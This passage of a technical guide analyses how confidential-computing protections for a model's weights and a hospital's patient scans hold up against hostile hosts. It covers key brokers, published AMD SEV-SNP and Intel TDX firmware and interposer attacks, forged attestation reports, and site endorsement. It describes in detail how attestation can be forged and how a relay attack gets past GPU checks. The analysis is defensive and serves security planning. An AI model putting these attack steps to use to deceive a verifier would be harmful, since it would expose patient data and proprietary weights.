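The model company can send its weights to an operator's storage without trusting that storage, as long as a key broker elsewhere holds the decryption key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a system for a company that licenses its model to a customer. Applied to the hospital, with a key pair to protect the delivery, the process would be:

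1. The model company encrypts the weights on its own computers and uploads the result to the operator's storage.
2. It gives the broker the decryption key and a policy that lists the approved hardware, firmware and software.
3. The workload starts inside a TEE and creates a key pair. The private key stays in the TEE.
4. The workload requests a nonce from the broker and puts a hash of the nonce and its public key in the processor's report. It sends this report to the broker with the public key and the GPU evidence.
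5. The broker has a verifier check the evidence, then applies the policy.
6. If everything passes, the broker wraps the weights' key, which means encrypting it with the workload's public key.
7. The workload unwraps the key, decrypts the weights in private memory and sends them to the GPU over its encrypted link.

Someone who relays this request gets only a wrapped key. But as with Cocos AI's handshake, the protection fails if the workload's private key leaks. A leak could be worse here, because the weights' key can decrypt every stored copy of the model, while a stolen connection exposes only the data sent over it. The company should therefore use a new workload key for each request and a different weights key for each model version.

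The policy also has to distinguish between workloads on the same machine. Confidential AI runs several applications inside one confidential virtual machine, using its own version of Kubernetes. The applications all share that virtual machine's launch measurement, so if the broker checked only that measurement, any of them could obtain another's key. Confidential AI therefore ties each key to a particular application image and its start-up arguments. Trusted software in the virtual machine has to identify the application, because the cluster's control software could report a false identity.

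### When the cluster's control software is hostile

In ordinary Kubernetes, the control plane decides which machines run which applications and gives each application an identity. A secrets broker trusts these identities, so anyone who takes over the control plane can give a malicious program the hospital application's identity and collect its keys.

With attested key release, the broker ignores that identity and relies on evidence signed by the hardware. The workload fails the broker's check if the control plane starts a modified image, runs the approved one on an ordinary server, or changes start-up arguments that the policy covers. The control plane can carry messages between the workload and the broker but cannot unwrap the key.

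The workload also needs to authenticate the broker. Otherwise, the control plane could direct it to a fake broker and supply different encrypted weights with a matching key. The approved software would then load a tampered model and might give the hospital wrong diagnoses. Putting the genuine broker's public key in the measured image prevents this.

A mistake in the policy can undo all of this. For example, the critical flaw in Contrast's generated policies meant that a hostile host could replace some images without the policy detecting it.

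### When the broker fails

A compromised broker can release every key it holds, whatever the evidence shows. The weights could then leave the operator's storage as readable files, even if every TEE was working correctly. Carina Hilt of the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, similarly said in remarks quoted in the IETF draft that confidential computing does not remove dependence on services such as identity and key management.

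Confidential AI runs its broker in a confidential virtual machine, so the model company can check the broker's evidence before giving it any keys. This protects against the broker's host, but not against a flaw in the broker's software or an administrator who can change its policies. The company can keep the release log on a separate system and require two people to approve policy changes.

The hospital and the model company should use separate brokers. An attacker who broke into the company's broker could then get the key to the weights but not the key to the hospital's stored scans. For especially valuable weights, the company could split the key between two brokers under different administrators, so that an attacker would have to compromise both.

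After a compromise, the company can re-encrypt the weights with a new key. This protects new copies, but not any old encrypted copy the attacker has kept. Removing a key from the broker also does not stop workloads that already have it from using it.

If the broker is merely unavailable, running workloads can continue because they already have their keys, but new or restarted workloads cannot decrypt the model. An unavailable verifier has the same effect, because the broker should refuse requests it cannot check. At the hospital, a power cut at one site could then become a longer outage, because the spare machines at another site could not load the model.

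The model company can run several copies of the broker with different operators, although each copy is another target for an attacker. If the scans are urgent, the hospital should also keep a standby workload running with the model already loaded, and test whether it can take over while the broker is switched off.

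## Judging the protection when the host's owner controls its software

A key broker releases the model's weights because a processor has signed a report. If the host's owner can get around that processor's protection, careful handling of nonces and keys achieves little. The owner considered here controls the hypervisor and can replace the BIOS, the motherboard firmware that sets up a server before its operating system starts, but does not open the machine. Opening it would also allow attacks with interposers, circuit boards placed between processor and memory. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one such attack that works against both AMD and Intel.

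AMD and Intel designed confidential virtual machines to stop an attacker who controls the host's software, and both treat the BIOS as untrusted. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that let the host's owner take over a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. AMD has released fixes for four of them and part of the fix for the fifth. The hospital needs to know which flaws its verifier can rule out, and whether the operator's Intel site is safer.

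### A table that has to protect itself

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. An entry takes 16 bytes and covers a 4-kibibyte page, so a server with 4 tebibytes of memory needs a large table:

4 TiB ÷ 4 KiB × 16 bytes = 16 GiB

The table is too big to keep inside the processor, so AMD stores it in the same memory that it protects. Some of its entries cover the table's own pages and stop the hypervisor from writing to them. Until those entries exist, however, the table cannot protect itself, which *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls a catch-22.

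AMD addresses this by having its security co-processor fill in the table while two temporary barriers, one at the main processor cores and one at the memory controller, block all other access. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barriers left a gap through which the hypervisor could still write to the table, and that corrupting one entry was enough to defeat SEV-SNP. They confirmed the flaw on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations of AMD server processors that support SEV-SNP.

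Researchers reported RMPocalypse to AMD in February 2025, and AMD published a bulletin on it that October. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a server maker's notice to customers, lists the affected processors as the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had released fixes, but a bulletin from AMD (2026) in February included another flaw that allowed writes to the reverse map table during set-up.

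All five attacks end by tampering with a small record that the co-processor keeps for each confidential virtual machine. The record includes the launch measurement and whether the host may use debugging commands. The co-processor encrypts the record, but only the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it, so an attacker who can change the table can overwrite the record.

### Corrupting the path to memory

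The co-processor's writes have to travel to memory over the Infinity Fabric, AMD's network for connecting the parts of a processor. The BIOS sets some of the network's routes, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. AMD therefore has to check settings made by firmware it does not trust. The four attacks of 2026 all exploit settings that AMD failed to check or lock.

**Fabricked.** The BIOS is supposed to ensure that the routing settings are locked before the operating system starts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the co-processor never checked whether they were locked, and that when it wrote to memory, the fabric applied its device routes before its memory routes. With a modified BIOS and hypervisor, they could stop the table's initial entries from reaching memory. The co-processor still reported a successful start, although the table held whatever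 the hypervisor had put there.

The team then turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let the host read and change all of the virtual machine's memory. Over 1,006 trials this took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The team tested only a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, because it had no suitable motherboard for the older generations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists firmware fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD sent the fixes to server makers in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026.

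**BreakFAST.** The second attack needs no change to the BIOS. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could place the control registers of other components on the chip at addresses that the co-processor treated as ordinary memory. When the hypervisor requested a routine service at those addresses, the co-processor changed the registers instead of memory. The hypervisor could not have made these changes itself, but the co-processor has the highest privilege on the chip and used that privilege even for the hypervisor's requests.

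The researchers used this to switch off the check that keeps attached devices out of confidential memory. They could then forge attestation and enable debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time.

**Staleus.** Processor cores keep recent values in caches, so main memory can hold older ones. The hardware normally ensures that every component reads the latest value. Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) describes a setting that the hypervisor could change to make the co-processor ignore the caches. The co-processor then worked from old data, and a later write from a cache could replace what it had just stored. The attack used this to forge the virtual machine's record and enable debugging. Like BreakFAST, Staleus works after the table has been set up, so a safe start alone would not prevent it.

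The researchers report a 100% success rate on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* states that exploitation depends on precise timing. Both can be true, since an attacker could get the timing right every time. However, the measured success rate is the better guide to the risk.

**Mior**, the most recent of the five attacks, again targets the set-up phase. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, says they sent the co-processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled. They used a graphics card because, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they believe the co-processor reads values back to check them, and the card could return the expected ones. The start-up checks passed, but part of the real table remained empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

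Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as that card. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on one EPYC 9135. In one test, the team enabled debugging and read and changed a virtual machine's memory. In another, it copied a harmless virtual machine's launch measurement into the record of a malicious one. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable but have not tested them.

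Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the Fabricked fix does not stop it. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. The makers then have to turn that into BIOS updates, which operators have to install. Few of the hospital's possible suppliers are likely to have done so.

Fabricked and Mior require changing the BIOS, which is much harder for an outsider who has broken into the hypervisor than for the host's owner. Schlüter and colleagues note that some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, but SEV-SNP does not check for this protection, and large cloud providers often design their own boards.

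### Why a forged report passes the verifier

The co-processor measures a virtual machine once, when the machine starts, and stores the result in the record. When software in the virtual machine later requests a report, the co-processor signs the stored value without measuring again, so the report carries a genuine signature even if someone has replaced that value.

Suppose the operator starts an altered copy of the hospital's image that saves every scan, and replaces the copy's stored measurement with the approved image's. When the hospital's verifier requests evidence, the report contains the right nonce, the certificate chain leads to AMD, and the measurement matches the reference value. The altered software can also put its own public key in the report, so the key broker would encrypt the weights' key for the attacker. A stricter list of approved measurements would not help, because the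 forged measurement is on it.

The operator can also defeat the check by enabling debugging later. The first report is then accurate, because the operator changes the record only after the hospital has sent its scans. Repeating the attestation would not reliably reveal the change, since an operator who can rewrite the record could probably restore it before each new report. The GPU's protection fails along with the virtual machine's.

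The firmware version is harder to forge than the measurement, because AMD's signing key changes with the version. A verifier can therefore refuse a vulnerable machine by requiring a version in which AMD has fixed the flaw, even if the operator could have forged every measurement on that machine.

### Faults in the processor core

StackWarp and Skyfall exploit flaws in the processor core that runs the virtual machine, without tampering with the Reverse Map Table. StackWarp lets the hypervisor corrupt the guest's state, and Skyfall lets the hypervisor read it.

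A program uses its stack pointer to find its current working data and the place to resume after a subroutine. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reports an undocumented control bit that lets the hypervisor shift this pointer inside a running SEV-SNP virtual machine. The attack requires simultaneous multithreading (hyperthreading), because the hypervisor has to run on the other hardware thread of the virtual machine's core. The flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors.

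The team demonstrated four complete attacks. It recovered an RSA private key, got past an SSH password check, and gained administrator rights in two ways, one of which ran code in the guest's kernel. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) adds that a single faulty signature was enough to recover the RSA key.

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel through StackWarp could request a genuine report containing the attacker's own key, rather than forge one. The launch measurement would still be correct because the virtual machine started with the approved image.

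AMD released microcode updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025. Ruiyi Zhang recommends also turning off hyperthreading temporarily for virtual machines that need strong integrity protection. The hospital can check this setting remotely because, according to Giersfeld and colleagues, the launch settings in AMD's report include whether the virtual machine may run with hyperthreading. A tenant who forbids hyperthreading gives up some processor capacity, but this may have little effect on the workload if the GPU does most of the computation.

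The Skyfall attack, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, only reads data. A core predicts where in its cache a value is by comparing short hashes of memory addresses. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the core may briefly use the wrong value before it finishes checking the prediction. Earlier attacks exploited this prediction for ordinary program addresses. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' project page, reports that AMD's processors also use such hashes for physical and internal addresses, including those of protected data.

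The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start after the core has loaded part of the virtual machine's saved state. AMD's usual clean-up does not happen in this case, so the hypervisor can recover what remains in the cache. The researchers obtained register contents and a disk encryption key from a test virtual machine. To get the key, they modified the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. This made the test easier than a real attack, although they say a hypervisor could use a known single-stepping tool to stop the guest at the same moment.

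A single stolen key could expose the model's weights. AMD dated its Skyfall microcode 12 August 2026 and planned to supply platform firmware to server makers in November.

### Intel TDX under the same attacker

Intel also has to check a platform that untrusted firmware has configured, but it uses signed Intel code and microcode on the main processor rather than a separate co-processor. Staleus concludes that its attack does not apply to TDX or Arm's CCA for this reason. TDX also stops host software from reading or writing a virtual machine's ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding blocks only writing, as Wilke notes in a doctoral dissertation.

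The shorter list of attacks on TDX is weaker evidence of its security than it seems. Before developing Fabricked, Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel's checks but found them proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD partly because it had published source code for its co-processor firmware. Google's earlier review of TDX found no weakness that a malicious BIOS could exploit, but the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code. Since most of the AMD attacks come from one research group, the difference in numbers partly reflects what that group could inspect.

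With closer access, Google found serious flaws in TDX 1.5. Its joint review with Intel, published in February 2026, identified five vulnerabilities. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, concerned live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another host. A malicious host could enable debugging on a virtual machine that allowed migration, then read its entire decrypted state, even after attestation, when the virtual machine already held secrets. Fabricked gives an attacker much the same access on AMD.

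Intel's engineers took part in the review, and Intel fixed the flaws in updated versions of the TDX module. A verifier can refuse older modules by checking the version in the quote against Intel's current data. The quote also shows whether a virtual machine allows migration. The hospital could forbid migration to avoid this class of flaw, but it would then have to restart the model whenever the operator needs to empty a server for maintenance.

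Some attacks work on both makers' processors. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, a 2024 attack in which the hypervisor sends false interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop its current task and run other code. The false interrupts could change a guest's data and the order in which it ran its program. A change to the guest's Linux kernel fixed the flaw, so the hospital can exclude it by approving only measurements of images with that change. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) studies what TDX leaks through side channels.

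On this evidence, a fully updated TDX server is the safer choice for now against an owner willing to rewrite the BIOS, mainly because the Mior fix is still rolling out to AMD servers. That advantage could disappear once operators have installed the fix, or if someone finds another flaw in Intel's closed code.

### What the makers' responses tell a tenant

AMD acknowledged the reported flaws and developed fixes, but its severity scores are a poor guide for tenants. AMD rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and Staleus 4.0. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scoring system. The scores are low partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That makes sense for an ordinary server, but a tenant of a confidential virtual machine has to assume the attacker already has those rights.

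The scores for Fabricked and Staleus also include no loss of confidentiality, although both teams gained access to a virtual machine's memory. AMD (2026) rated one of the two BreakFAST flaws 8.5 because it could let an attacker run code in the security co-processor. The hospital should base its decisions on what the researchers demonstrated and use the score only as a prompt to read further.

Researchers normally disclose a flaw privately to the manufacturer and wait for a fix before publishing. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must also learn of the flaw early enough to install the fix, even though they are the possible attackers. With Fabricked, server makers had the fixed firmware more than four months before AMD published its bulletin. Tenants cannot learn about such a flaw during that period, but they can reduce their exposure by requiring new firmware soon after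 it becomes available, without waiting to hear what it fixes.

### Versions a verifier can require

Fabricked is the easiest of the recent AMD flaws to exclude. AMD publishes the minimum value for the SNP firmware part of the version number in an attestation report:

- EPYC 7003 (Zen 3): 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4
- EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4): 0x1C
- EPYC 9005 (Zen 5): 0x5

Later firmware normally keeps earlier fixes, so these minimums probably exclude RMPocalypse as well.

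AMD delivered the fixes for BreakFAST and Staleus in the same platform packages as the Fabricked fix, but its bulletins for these two attacks give no minimum version for a verifier to require. AMD removed the minimum versions from the BreakFAST bulletin in September 2026. Requiring the Fabricked minimum versions is still sensible, because a machine that fails to meet them probably lacks all three fixes. A machine that meets them could have the new SNP firmware without every other change in the package, so the hospital should also ask the operator which BIOS release is installed, although it will have only the operator's word for the answer.

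The version number in AMD's report also has a part for microcode, where AMD fixed StackWarp and began its fix for Skyfall. The hospital should take the minimum values from AMD's bulletins and confirm on a test machine that the reported version changes after the update. If it doesn't, the verifier cannot tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

The August firmware is only part of the planned fix for Mior. Until an operator can show that it has also installed the December platform firmware, the hospital should not rely on SEV-SNP for protection against an owner who might attack it. In the meantime, the hospital could use the Intel site for its scans, or use the AMD sites only for work it would trust the operator to see. An operator with many servers must also decide how quickly to move jobs off unpatched ones.

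The table summarises the attacks. "Genuine" means that the report's signature and measurement are correct, even though the virtual machine is no longer safe.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect on confidentiality | Effect on attestation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Host can read guest memory | Forged measurement | AMD firmware, announced October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Host can read guest memory | Forged measurement | Firmware from November and December 2025; verifier can require it |
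| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Host can read guest memory | Forged measurement | Same packages as Fabricked; no minimum version listed |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Host can read guest memory | Forged record behind the report | Same packages as Fabricked for Zen 4 and 5; no minimum version listed |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Host can read guest memory | Forged measurement | SEV firmware from August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
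| StackWarp | Hypervisor, on the same core as the guest | Host can steal keys and take over the guest | Genuine | Microcode from July and October 2025; hyperthreading off for sensitive work |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Host can read registers and keys | Genuine | Microcode from August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| TDX migration flaw | Hypervisor, with migration allowed | Host can read the guest's full state | Genuine report from before the attack | Updated TDX module; verifier can also refuse migration |
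| Heckler (AMD and Intel) | Hypervisor | Host can break into the guest | Genuine | Updated guest kernel, visible in the launch measurement |

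## Judging the protection when someone can open the machine

Firmware updates fix most of the flaws that a host's owner can exploit through software, and a verifier can refuse machines without those updates. An interposer, placed between the processor and a memory module, exploits the way the processor encrypts memory. That encryption is built into the silicon, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change it. The hospital therefore needs to know who can open the machine.

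### Two economies in memory encryption

AMD and Intel server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a similar mode. The processor mixes the physical address into the encryption, so the same value gives different ciphertext at two addresses. But the encryption is deterministic, so a program that writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice under the same key produces the same ciphertext both times.

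Someone watching the memory connection can learn from the repetition without breaking the cipher. Suppose the hospital's software stores each scan's result at one address, as either "urgent" or "routine". The observer sees only two ciphertexts, and can read every result after learning one of them from elsewhere. A technical paper by Intel (2026) calls a list that matches ciphertexts to their values a dictionary. It suggests mixing random values into data that has few possible values. Adding random values once only makes the dictionary larger, while adding new ones on every write protects better but takes more storage.

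Cryptographic keys are exposed in a similar way, because signing software may look up values in an order that depends on the key. The model's weights are safer from a passive observer. Intel says AES-XTS keeps data confidential from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, and weights loaded once and never changed are close to that case. An attacker would probably do better to steal a key and use it to obtain the weights.

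The second shortcut is that server processors do not guarantee memory freshness against someone with physical access. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. If an attacker stops a write from reaching the memory chips, the old ciphertext stays there and still decrypts correctly. For example, if an attacker blocked the hospital's software from overwriting one patient's scan with the next patient's, the model would read the first scan again.

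Intel's earlier SGX for PCs varied the encryption on every write and protected against replay. But it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Chuang and colleagues explain the weaker design as a way to reach 1 TB. Freshness normally requires a counter for each block of memory. At 8 bytes for every 64-byte block, the counters for a large server would need:

1 TiB ÷ 64 bytes × 8 bytes = 128 GiB

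Designers can pack counters more tightly, but an attacker could replay the counters too, so the processor has to check them against further counters, up to one it keeps on the chip. More memory means more levels to check, and each level can add another memory access to an ordinary read. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) attributes the efficiency of AES-XTS to doing without such counters. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, reports that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because of its performance.

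The savings were easier to justify when physical attacks looked expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite about $170,000 as an earlier estimate for the equipment.

### Four attacks with cheap hardware

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that cost far less.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Observes traffic | Stole an SGX attestation key |
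| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects reads and writes | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Observes traffic | Stole an attestation key that works for SGX and TDX; stole signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards writes | Exposed a TDX virtual machine's memory and forged a TDX measurement; more limited effect on SEV-SNP |

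The costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or research.

The DDR4 attacks may still matter at the hospital's AMD site, because NVIDIA supports confidential GPU systems with AMD's Milan processors, which use DDR4. The hospital should ask which processor generation that site has. Intel tied both attacks to its third-generation Xeons, which are too old for the confidential GPU systems that NVIDIA supports.

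TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the host's software, which the operator already has, but DDRop would be easier to carry out in a working data centre. TEE.fail relied on bulky second-hand laboratory equipment and had to slow the memory down. DDRop uses a board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker needs physical access only for that installation and does the rest through software.

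Against a physical attacker on DDR5, the results favor AMD, reversing the earlier preference for Intel. TEE.fail extracted the key behind Intel's attestation, but on AMD's Zen 5 it extracted keys from a program inside the virtual machine. DDRop forged attestation only on TDX. AMD is still vulnerable, because TEE.fail worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on. The same method might reveal the private key that the hospital's workload uses to unwrap the key to the model's weights.

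### From a stolen key to an unprotected GPU

Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed enclave, whose key certifies the keys that sign reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key from a server that Intel rated "UpToDate". They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any report on an ordinary computer. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a network that uses TEEs, reports in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that a forged quote with nonsensical measurements also received the "UpToDate" status. According to the post, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

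Nobody needed to steal NVIDIA's key to defeat the GPU check as well. In the hospital's case, the attack would work like this:

1. The hospital sends a nonce to a computer that it believes is a confidential GPU server. The computer has no TEE.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine confidential GPU in another computer and gets back a genuine GPU report.
3. The attacker writes a TDX quote containing the approved measurements and signs it with a key certified by the stolen one.
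4. The hospital's verifier accepts both reports, and the hospital sends its scans to the unprotected computer.

Chuang and colleagues got two applications to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. Both were built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Binding the GPU report to the processor report does not prevent this attack, because an attacker who can sign a processor report can put the right hash in it.

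An attacker can use one stolen key to make any number of fake machines appear genuine. But every quote signed with that key still traces back to the Intel certificate of the chip the key was taken from, and site endorsement uses that link.

### DDRop under TDX's two integrity modes

By default, TDX uses logical integrity mode, in which the hardware marks memory that belongs to a TEE and checks the mark on each read. Cryptographic integrity mode adds a short check value to every 64-byte line. Intel stores this value in memory space otherwise used for error correction, so turning the mode on leaves the server less able to correct memory faults.

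The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) starts with a virtual machine that the attacker controls. When the TDX module prepares a new page table for it, the interposer discards the writes that should clear the table. The table keeps old contents chosen by the attacker, which let the virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.

In the default mode, the attacker can use this access against another tenant. The researchers corrupted the protected record that says whether a victim's virtual machine is in debug mode. Without the victim's key, they could only write data that decrypted to random values, but each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The host could then copy the victim's memory in readable form, as with Fabricked. Restoring the original record hid the change from later reports.

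Cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack on another tenant, because the check value depends on the key of the virtual machine that owns the memory. It does not stop attackers from changing their own virtual machine, because they are entitled to use its key. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that a second attack works in both modes. They replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate workload, and the TDX module then signed a valid report for a machine with a backdoor.

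The stronger mode is therefore worth using to protect scans already inside a running virtual machine. It does much less for the key broker, which could still release the weights' key to an impostor. After Battering RAM, Intel recommended the mode as additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses. Intel's technical paper, published five months before DDRop, lists no protection against physical replay in either mode. An attacker who replays an old line of memory also replays its matching check value, so the check cannot detect that the line is out of date.

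Cryptographic integrity is available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The hospital should ask the operator to turn it on and to show how a verifier can confirm the setting.

### Testing the makers' exclusion of physical access

Intel said that attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the protection AES-XTS offers, citing its own 2021 publication, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

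The chip makers disclosed their exclusions for physical attacks in advance, but buyers could easily miss them. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 Ars Technica report, found that none of the makers stated the exclusions prominently. The makers also promoted TEEs for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat. More than a dozen other organisations gave assurances that the report called confusing, misleading or false.

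How much the exclusion matters depends on who has the machine.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable for a guarded data centre. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider is unlikely to reach a server, and an employee who attached laboratory equipment to one would probably be noticed. The engineer considers an interposer attack too "loud" for most insiders, but was writing about equipment like TEE.fail's, and the argument is weaker for a small board that needs one short visit. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. A government might not need an interposer, since it could make its demands through the provider's lawyers.

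If the hospital's operator is a small company with racks at three sites, one employee may have both the administrator password and the key to the rack, which is all DDRop requires. The company may also rent space in a building where other companies' technicians come and go. Rezabek and colleagues trust data centres on the grounds that operators have little economic incentive to tamper with machines. A large provider could lose its whole business if one theft were discovered, but a small firm in financial trouble might be tempted to steal a valuable model. The hospital should inspect the locks, cameras and access records, and require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server.

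In a network of anonymous owners, the exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the protection, because the likely attacker owns the machine and has unlimited time alone with it. WireTap demonstrated its attack on four blockchain networks and advised against letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. TEE.fail obtained the master key that all of Secret Network's validators share by attacking a single node. Adding owners can help a network detect wrong answers, since an honest one may notice a difference, but it makes secrecy worse if every owner's machine holds the same secret. The model company should not release its weights to such a network based on TDX or SEV-SNP evidence alone.

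### Proving who holds the machine

The engineer at Ritual uses Google Cloud to show that ordinary attestation does not reveal who has a chip. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable server can run it at home and produce TDX evidence that looks the same as evidence from Google's data centre. In the first half of 2026, Google was reportedly working on a way to tell the two apart.

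The remedy is site endorsement, in which an organisation signs a statement that it physically controls a particular chip. Four schemes provide it in different ways.

AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces the key that an SEV-SNP chip normally uses to sign reports. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed it keeps for each registered cloud provider, and the key's certificate connects the report to that provider. Verifiers need to change little to support it, because they already have to follow the signing key's certificate back to AMD. But AMD intends the VLEK for cloud providers, so a small hosting firm probably cannot get one.

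Any owner can use Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). The owner signs a certificate containing a machine identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate for the chip, and the verifier compares the two. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer works. According to the forum post, the software for POE had not yet shipped, but Sakurai's September 2026 paper lists it as part of Intel's attestation software. POE works only with SGX and TDX.

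Data Center Execution Assurance, the defence from Rezabek and colleagues, ties a TEE's report to a physical or virtual Trusted Platform Module. To make this a site endorsement, the cloud provider certifies that the module is its own. The approach can use equipment that many servers already have, but it makes the hospital depend on the module's security as well as the processor's. It is also slower. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical module and 300 from a virtual one.

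TEE Anchor, which Sakurai developed at the Japanese company Acompany, needs no such module and works across SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. It uses the unique identifier that each of these technologies already includes in its evidence or certificates.

### A certificate for each chip

The operator registers each server once:

1. It collects the server's attestation evidence and checks the relevant report or certificate against the chip maker's root certificate.
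2. It extracts the chip's identifier.
3. It puts the identifier and the type of TEE in a new certificate, and signs this with a key that leads back to the operator's own root certificate.
4. It publishes the certificate chain.

When the hospital later wants to send scans, its verifier adds a few checks to the usual procedure:

1. It carries out ordinary attestation and stops if the machine fails.
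2. It checks the operator's certificate chain against a root certificate that the hospital already holds, and can also check whether the operator has revoked the certificate.
3. It takes the chip identifier from the verified evidence and compares it with the one in the operator's certificate.
4. It accepts the machine only if the identifiers and the types of TEE match.

An attacker who has stolen the attestation key from a server at home can write any measurement into a report, but Intel's certificate for the stolen key still contains that server's identifier. The operator never signed a certificate for that server, so the hospital refuses the report. The same comparison excludes a DDRop impostor running on a server the operator does not own. Sakurai chose the chip identifier over the attestation key because the key changes with every firmware update, and the operator would have to issue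 new certificates each time.

The extra checks added about 5.2 milliseconds to TDX verification, an increase of 36%. They added 5.5 milliseconds for SGX with Microsoft's remote verifier, an increase of only 4.5%, because ordinary verification there already included a network request. Checking for revocation made almost no difference, and registering a server took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. Sakurai tested CCA on an emulator, for lack of hardware. The timings exclude producing the evidence and sending it to the verifier, so the checks would be a smaller share of the whole process, and the hospital would barely notice them.

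TEE Anchor can also limit the damage from a diverted connection, because an attacker could send the scans only to another endorsed machine. If the operator used a separate intermediate certificate for each site, the hospital could reject chips from a site where it may not process patient data. A scheduler could apply the same rule before placing a job. Sakurai argues that endorsement also stops relay attacks on attested TLS when the evidence includes the server's key. That argument depends on physical attacks being the only way to extract the key, but software attacks such as Skyfall have recovered keys from confidential virtual machines, so the hospital should still bind the evidence to the connection.

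For a few rented servers, the hospital may not need a full certificate system. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors known to be in secure places. The operator could give the hospital the identifiers of the rented servers during a site visit, and the verifier could reject any other server. Certificates become more useful when servers change often or several customers need the same list.

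### Insiders and tampering before delivery

An endorsement cannot rule out a dishonest insider. If a technician at the approved site installs an interposer, the chip's identifier stays the same and the operator's certificate is still valid. Sakurai leaves this case outside TEE Anchor's threat model and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. Revocation helps only after someone discovers the tampering.

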